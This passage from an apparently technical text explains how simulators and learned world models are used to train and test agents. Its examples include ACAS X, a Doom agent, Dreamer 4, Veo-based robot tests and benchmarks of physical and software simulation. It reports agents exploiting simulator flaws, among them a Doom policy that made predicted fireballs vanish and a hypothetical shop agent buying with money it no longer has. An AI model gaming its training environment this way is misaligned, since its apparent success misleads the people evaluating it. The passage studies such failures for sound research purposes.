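For example, suppose one real pilot in 1,000 ignores an advisory and half of these cases end in a near-collision. The real rate is then 500 in a million, about 170 times the bound of 3 in a million. A simulator in which every pilot obeys could still produce a million clean runs. A billion clean runs would lower the bound to 3 in a billion without changing the real rate. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a web page from a Massachusetts computing centre, mentions billions of virtual flight hours. Three billion hours without a failure would support a rate below one per billion hours, but only for the simulated pilots and aircraft. The simulation lemma does not help either,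 because it bounds only the average return.

A simulator can sometimes include a dangerous movement without modelling its cause. For example, if simulated pilots sometimes descend against an advisory at random, the simulator can show the consequences without simulating a controller. But someone has to think of adding this behaviour, and a test can estimate how often the resulting failure occurs only if the simulated pilots behave this way about as often as pilots in real traffic.

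### Checks in layers, and their cost

ACAS X is good evidence that a coarse model can be adequate for computing a policy if people check the policy outside that model. Each check included some of what the model had left out.

| Check | What it added | What it still left out | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated traffic | Turns and realistic speeds | Behaviour missing from the radar data | Up to 75 million encounters |
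| Adaptive stress testing | Rare combinations of events, a third aircraft | Sensor noise, pilots who disobey | Thousands of starting positions |
| Formal analysis | Continuous motion | Turns, sensor noise, later advisories | 649 billion table entries |
| Scripted flights | Real aircraft, sensors and pilots | Encounters too dangerous to fly | 279 encounters |
| Operational evaluation | Ordinary traffic across the United States | Events too rare to occur in the period | 9 months |

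Adding layers of evaluation helps only when they leave out different things. The stress tests and the formal analysis both assumed noise-free sensors, so neither could assess how well ACAS X tracks other aircraft when the sensors are wrong. The operational evaluation led to changes in the tracking software and in the warnings that precede an advisory.

Test flights are far too few to measure the rate of rare failures. Even if the 279 scripted encounters had been a random sample of real ones and had all gone well, they would show only that the failure rate was below about 1%, by the rule of three. Jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours, according to Katz and colleagues. Confirming a rate that low would take nearly 2 billion hours without a collision, or 26 years of the world's jet traffic. The developers therefore used the scripted flights mainly to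 find design problems and to check and update their simulation tools. Comparing simulated and real results served a similar purpose for the robots that slid along walls.

All this took much longer than computing the table. Tuning alone took 15 months, because the team had to repeat the simulations after each change. The standard was accepted about eight years after the Federal Aviation Administration began its support, and manufacturers still need approval for each installation. In service, TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they issue an advisory, and researchers and regulators collect these reports to find problems that the earlier checks missed.

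## Simulators that are learned from data instead of written

The designers of ACAS X chose the five variables in their model, so they could name what it left out. Engineers can also build a simulator without choosing any variables. They train a neural network, called a world model, on recordings until it can predict what follows from an action, then let an agent practise on the predictions. The network predicts either the next camera image or a compressed description of it, and training determines which details the description keeps.

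The compression is an abstraction map learned from data instead of written by hand. A typical network reduces each image to a short list of numbers and rebuilds an approximate image from them, and training lowers the average squared error over all the pixels. Suppose a 64 × 64 image shows a white ball covering nine pixels against a black wall. With brightness measured from 0 to 1, losing the ball adds 9 to the total squared error, and an error of 0.05 in the brightness of every other pixel adds about 10. Training therefore penalizes the two faults about equally, although an agent that has to dodge the ball needs those nine pixels more than all the rest.

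### The agent that put out fireballs

The best-known early demonstration comes from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*. Their agent played a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. The training had five steps:

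1. An agent that moved at random played 10,000 games, and the researchers recorded its actions and the images.
2. One network learned to compress each image to 64 numbers.
3. A second network, with a memory, learned to predict the next 64 numbers from the current ones and the action, and whether the player would die.
4. A very small policy, with 1,088 adjustable weights, trained entirely on these predictions, without the game or any images.
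5. The finished policy played the real game.

In some runs of the first experiments, the policy found ways to move that kept the predicted monsters from shooting at all. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber think such tricks were easier to find because the policy also received the prediction network's internal memory as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

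Their remedy was to make the predictions more random. The second network gives probabilities for what happens next, and a setting called the temperature, τ, changes how the simulator draws from them. For a choice between separate outcomes, the simulator replaces each probability p with one proportional to p^(1/τ). If a monster has a 10% chance of shooting at τ = 1, that chance rises to about 13% at τ = 1.15 and falls to about one in 3.5 billion at τ = 0.1.

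The table gives the average score and standard deviation of policies trained at different temperatures. The real scores come from 100 games each.

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

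A policy that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, higher than the policies trained at the two lowest temperatures. Those two policies had the highest scores in the learned model, so a designer without access to the real game would have chosen the worst temperature in the table. The researchers could identify 1.15 as the best only because they tested all five policies in the real game.

Extra randomness makes a trick less dependable, much as domain randomisation does, but it can't add anything the network failed to learn. The network in this experiment didn't keep track of the number of monsters, which did little harm because the policy only had to avoid fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber also warn that random play would not produce good enough recordings for harder tasks, because only an agent with some skill can reach certain parts of a world. They propose alternating between training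 the policy and using it to record new data.

Later methods try to detect unreliable predictions. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) introduces a method that carries the uncertainty of each predicted step over to the next, so that a long chain of uncertain predictions counts for less. This made it easier to detect predictions that had drifted from reality, but it can't help much when a model assigns low uncertainty to a wrong prediction.

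### Diamonds without playing the game

Finding a diamond in Minecraft is a much harder test. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) described an earlier world-model agent that was the first to find diamonds without human examples, but that agent learned by playing the game and had a simplified command for crafting. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which uses a keyboard and mouse and never plays the game during training. It trains only on the 2,541 hours of recordings that OpenAI paid players to make for VPT.

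Dreamer 4 has two main networks, with 2 billion parameters in total. One compresses the video frames, and the other turns random noise into the compressed next frame in four passes, where comparable models often take 64. On a single graphics processor, it generates 21 frames a second, slightly more than the game's 20.

Small errors build up when a model predicts from its own predictions. Hafner and colleagues reduced this buildup by adding a little noise to the earlier frames, which makes the model less sensitive to small faults in them. They also had the network predict the clean frame directly, because the usual target left fine errors that accumulated in long videos.

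Training has three phases. The world model first learns to predict the recordings. It then also learns to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining a log. In the last phase, the model stays fixed while the policy practises inside it, starting from recorded moments. A penalty keeps the policy close to the imitated behaviour, which probably also reduces the risk of exploits by discouraging the policy from entering situations that the recordings don't cover.

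In 1,000 one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time. It found diamonds in about seven games (0.7%). A pretrained vision-language model fine-tuned to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. The iron pickaxe result is therefore solid, but the diamond result shows only that finding diamonds is possible. Dreamer 4 also had help with planning, since it followed a fixed sequence of prompts that specified each task.

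To test the world models, a person played inside each one and tried to complete 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier model. After the player placed a few blocks of a wall, Oasis tended to add large structures that the player had not built.

Dreamer 4's model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play. If a player looks away from a house for longer than that and then turns back, the model generates the view with no record of the house. Items in the inventory sometimes change too. Hafner and colleagues describe the model as "far from a full clone of the game". More memory may not be enough, because a model also has to use that memory reliably when it contains the model's own predictions. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) reports that two of its four designs lost almost all recall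 of earlier rooms when predictions replaced real frames in the record.

### Robot policies tested in generated video

Researchers can also use a world model to test a policy that was trained elsewhere. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) adapted Veo 2, a text-to-video model, using a large set of robot recordings. The adapted model takes the current images from a two-armed robot's four cameras, along with the robot's planned movements, and generates the images that should follow. The policy reacts to those images as it would to real ones. Each test lasts eight seconds, and a person then judges whether the robot in the video succeeded.

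The team compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. They checked the predictions from this and later tests against more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The model ranked the eight versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved, so it is better suited to choosing between policies than to estimating how often one will fail.

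A further test covered scenes unlike those in the training data. The team used an image editor to change the background, add a small or large soft toy, or replace the object that the robot had to move, and then built the same scenes in reality. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86. The team also calculated a ranking error by finding, for each condition, the largest real difference in success between it and any condition that the model ranked on the wrong side of it, then averaging these differences. The error was 0.06, or six percentage points, so the conditions that the model ranked in the wrong order generally had similar real success rates.

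Those figures are good, but they describe one policy under very few conditions. If the correlation was calculated from only the four kinds of change, unrelated numbers would reach 0.86 or higher about 7% of the time. The comparison of several policies under each change is broader evidence, and it showed strong agreement for backgrounds and toys. With unfamiliar objects, every policy did so badly that they could hardly be ranked.

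The safety tests used scenes in which the danger depended on how the robot carried out an ambiguous request. In one, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand was near the block, and the gripper touched the hand in the generated video. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team repeated these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour.

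A test based only on a list of commands, like those for household planners, would miss the contact with the hand. The video shows the contact, but not how hard the gripper pressed. The team reports examples of dangers found with the model but not how many it missed, so a generated video in which nothing goes wrong is weak evidence that a policy is safe. The team names contact with small objects as a remaining difficulty, and gives an example in which a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another.

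### Interactive worlds and driving

Genie 3, also from Google DeepMind, generates many kinds of scenes that a user can move through. Hafner and colleagues could not include it in their Minecraft comparison because it accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button. An agent can't learn to craft a tool or close a gripper in a simulator that has no command for that action. Hafner and colleagues also think that Genie 3 and similar models still handle objects too imprecisely to train capable agents, and that many of these models need several processors to run one scene in real time.

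Driving needs fewer kinds of action, and developers have built separate world models for it. Vista, for example, generates video of the traffic ahead from camera images, the road layout and the car's actions. The British company Wayve has used its GAIA-3 model with edited scenes to evaluate safety. Such models can produce rain, debris or an odd vehicle, which a world of boxes and lines can't represent. But recordings of ordinary traffic contain few collisions, so a model that learns from them has few examples of what follows a bad decision, whereas Gigaflow registers every collision. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "predictive safety illusion" for a confident but wrong prediction that makes a dangerous action look safe.

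### Contact and hidden objects

*WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 video models on 300 robot tasks. Given a first image and a written instruction, each model generated a video of the robot doing the task. An automatic judge, trained on more than 12,000 human ratings, then checked the videos for seven kinds of error. Every model's two lowest scores were for contact and support. Contact errors include an object that rises while the gripper closes on empty space, or follows the gripper after being released. Support errors include objects that hover or fall at the wrong speed. The table gives the share of videos without each kind of error for the three best models and two weaker ones.

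| Model | Instruction followed (%) | Plausible contact (%) | Plausible support and motion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 | 99 | 85 | 85 |
| MiniMax H3 | 99 | 83 | 83 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 98 | 86 | 86 |
| Cosmos 3 | 89 | 58 | 57 |
| LTX-2.5 Distilled | 89 | 39 | 39 |

Even the best models made a contact error in about one video in seven. With LTX-2.5 Distilled, 89% of the videos followed the instruction and 61% contained a contact error, so at least half did both. In a policy test, a video like that could count as a success even though the robot never held the object.

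The scores depend on a judge that can make mistakes and was trained on videos from only a few models, including Cosmos 3, MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.0. The models also followed written instructions, whereas a simulator for policies has to follow the robot's movements. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) instead checked generated videos by having robots carry out the behaviour in them. It also found precise contact difficult, along with soft objects and long tasks.

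Object permanence means that objects continue to exist while hidden. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 150 types of animated scene to test whether models follow this rule and whether they make solid objects block each other. For example, two marked boxes close over different objects and swap places, and the model has to generate what appears when they open. Twenty people compared answers from 14 models, two at a time. A model that the researchers had trained on 1.5 million such clips came first among the four that continue a given video, and third overall. These rankings are relative, so they don't measure how often even the best model got the physics right.

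The group animated every training clip by hand, without a physics engine. To teach a learned simulator that objects persist, people had to notice that it hadn't learned this and then write scenes in which objects did persist. Different sensors may also help. In a cube-stacking test in *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026), a model that received touch readings kept track of hidden objects better than one that had only images. A touch sensor may still register a cube that the robot's hand hides from the camera.

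### Language models that play the environment

Agents that work with software, such as booking systems or databases, need places to practise too. Writing a working copy of each system takes a lot of effort, so some developers use a language model to simulate the system instead. The agent issues a command, and the language model predicts what the system would return.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measures how accurately language models simulate software environments. It describes three types of error, in which a model invents a plausible but false result (hallucination), contradicts itself within one reply (logical inconsistency), or loses track of earlier changes (state drift). The benchmark has 400 cases from 167 small software environments. In each case, the model receives the full current state, the agent's command and the code that carries it out. It must then predict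 the message to the agent and every change to the stored data. The correct answers come from running the code.

The table gives the lowest and highest scores among seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all without extended reasoning.

| Changes to the stored data | Message exactly right (%) | Resulting state exactly right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66–84 | 99–100 |
| 1 or 2 | 10–96 | 22–50 |
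| 3 to 6 | 12.5–81.5 | 8.5–17.5 |
| 7 to 12 | 8–74 | 4–28 |

Across all cases with five or more changes, the models got the state right only 2.7% to 12% of the time. Many predicted no change. The slight recovery in the last row comes mostly from commands that repeat one simple change many times.

Exact matching is a strict standard. Two models often lost points for the format of their messages, and no model can predict a time stamp that depends on when the code runs. Newer models, or the same ones with more reasoning, may also do better. But the test is lenient in supplying the correct state before every command. Errors never carry over from one command to the next, although they would in a real training session, so the test can't measure state drift. The best score for commands with a single change was 72%. At that rate, a model would get five such commands in a row right only about 19%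 of the time, if errors were independent.

Wrong states are hard to notice because the message can still be correct. For four of the models, the message was correct for 50% to 64% of the wrong states in cases with three or more changes. Suppose an agent in a simulated shop has €100 and buys an item for €60. The language model replies "purchase complete" and adds the item, but leaves the balance at €100. If the reward counts items bought, the agent can get more reward by buying a second item with money it no longer has. If the reward instead compares the final state with the correct one, an agent that rightly buys one item gets nothing, because the balance is still €100 when it should be €40.

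On average, training favours the right action only if that action is more likely than a wrong one to earn the reward. Scattered simulator errors usually shrink this difference and slow learning. A consistent error, such as a balance that never falls, can make a wrong action more likely to earn the reward, and more training then makes the agent worse.

Liu and colleagues trained a small model for this task. It predicted the state correctly in 45.3% of cases, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven, but its accuracy was still close to zero at five or more changes. Where the code exists, running it is safer. A language model makes sense for systems whose code is unavailable or would take too much work to write, but the benchmark's method of checking answers can't be used on those systems.

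### Can anyone list what is missing?

People who write a simulator can at least start a list of what it leaves out. Labiosa and Hanna knew that the rectangles in their simulator had no legs, because they hadn't programmed any. Such a list is never complete, and it doesn't show which omissions matter. Few papers on robots that follow directions mentioned whether sliding was on, and no one planned for cars to drive round a red light in the next lane. But once someone noticed these faults, they could find the rule responsible, change it and know that the change applied everywhere.

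A world model has no written rule to look up. Its omissions lie in millions or billions of weights, and people find them by testing for faults they have already thought of, such as hovering objects. Fixing a fault usually requires training on more data, which may change other predictions, so the earlier tests have to be run again.

What a learned simulator leaves out also depends on which recordings its developers choose. When Hafner and colleagues trained a model on Minecraft's ordinary landscape alone, it predicted poorly in the Nether, an underworld of lava and red rock. They also avoided selecting successful play to train the world model, because that would have made its predictions too optimistic. A model that has seen mainly successful attempts has little basis for predicting failure. A model trained on robot recordings could have the same problem if a laboratory keeps only the good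 demonstrations.

The best argument for learned models is that they cover things nobody can program well. The Gemini Robotics Team points out that a physics simulator needs a model of every object, that liquids, soft materials and people are particularly hard to simulate, and that matching the look of real camera images can take months. A video model can add a teacup or a person's hand to a scene from a short description. It can also learn from recordings in which some of the actions are missing. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, their model gained 85% to 100% of the accuracy that all the actions would have added, depending on the measure. When they supplied actions for the ordinary landscape but video alone for the Nether and another unusual region, it gained 76% to 80% in those two regions.

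Developers can also limit the learned part to something they can measure. ANYmal's actuator network, for example, predicts only joint torques, which an engineer can compare with measured ones, and it can't make an object vanish. Unlike the video model, it can't represent cloth or people, but any effects it leaves out without the developers knowing are confined to the robot's actuators.
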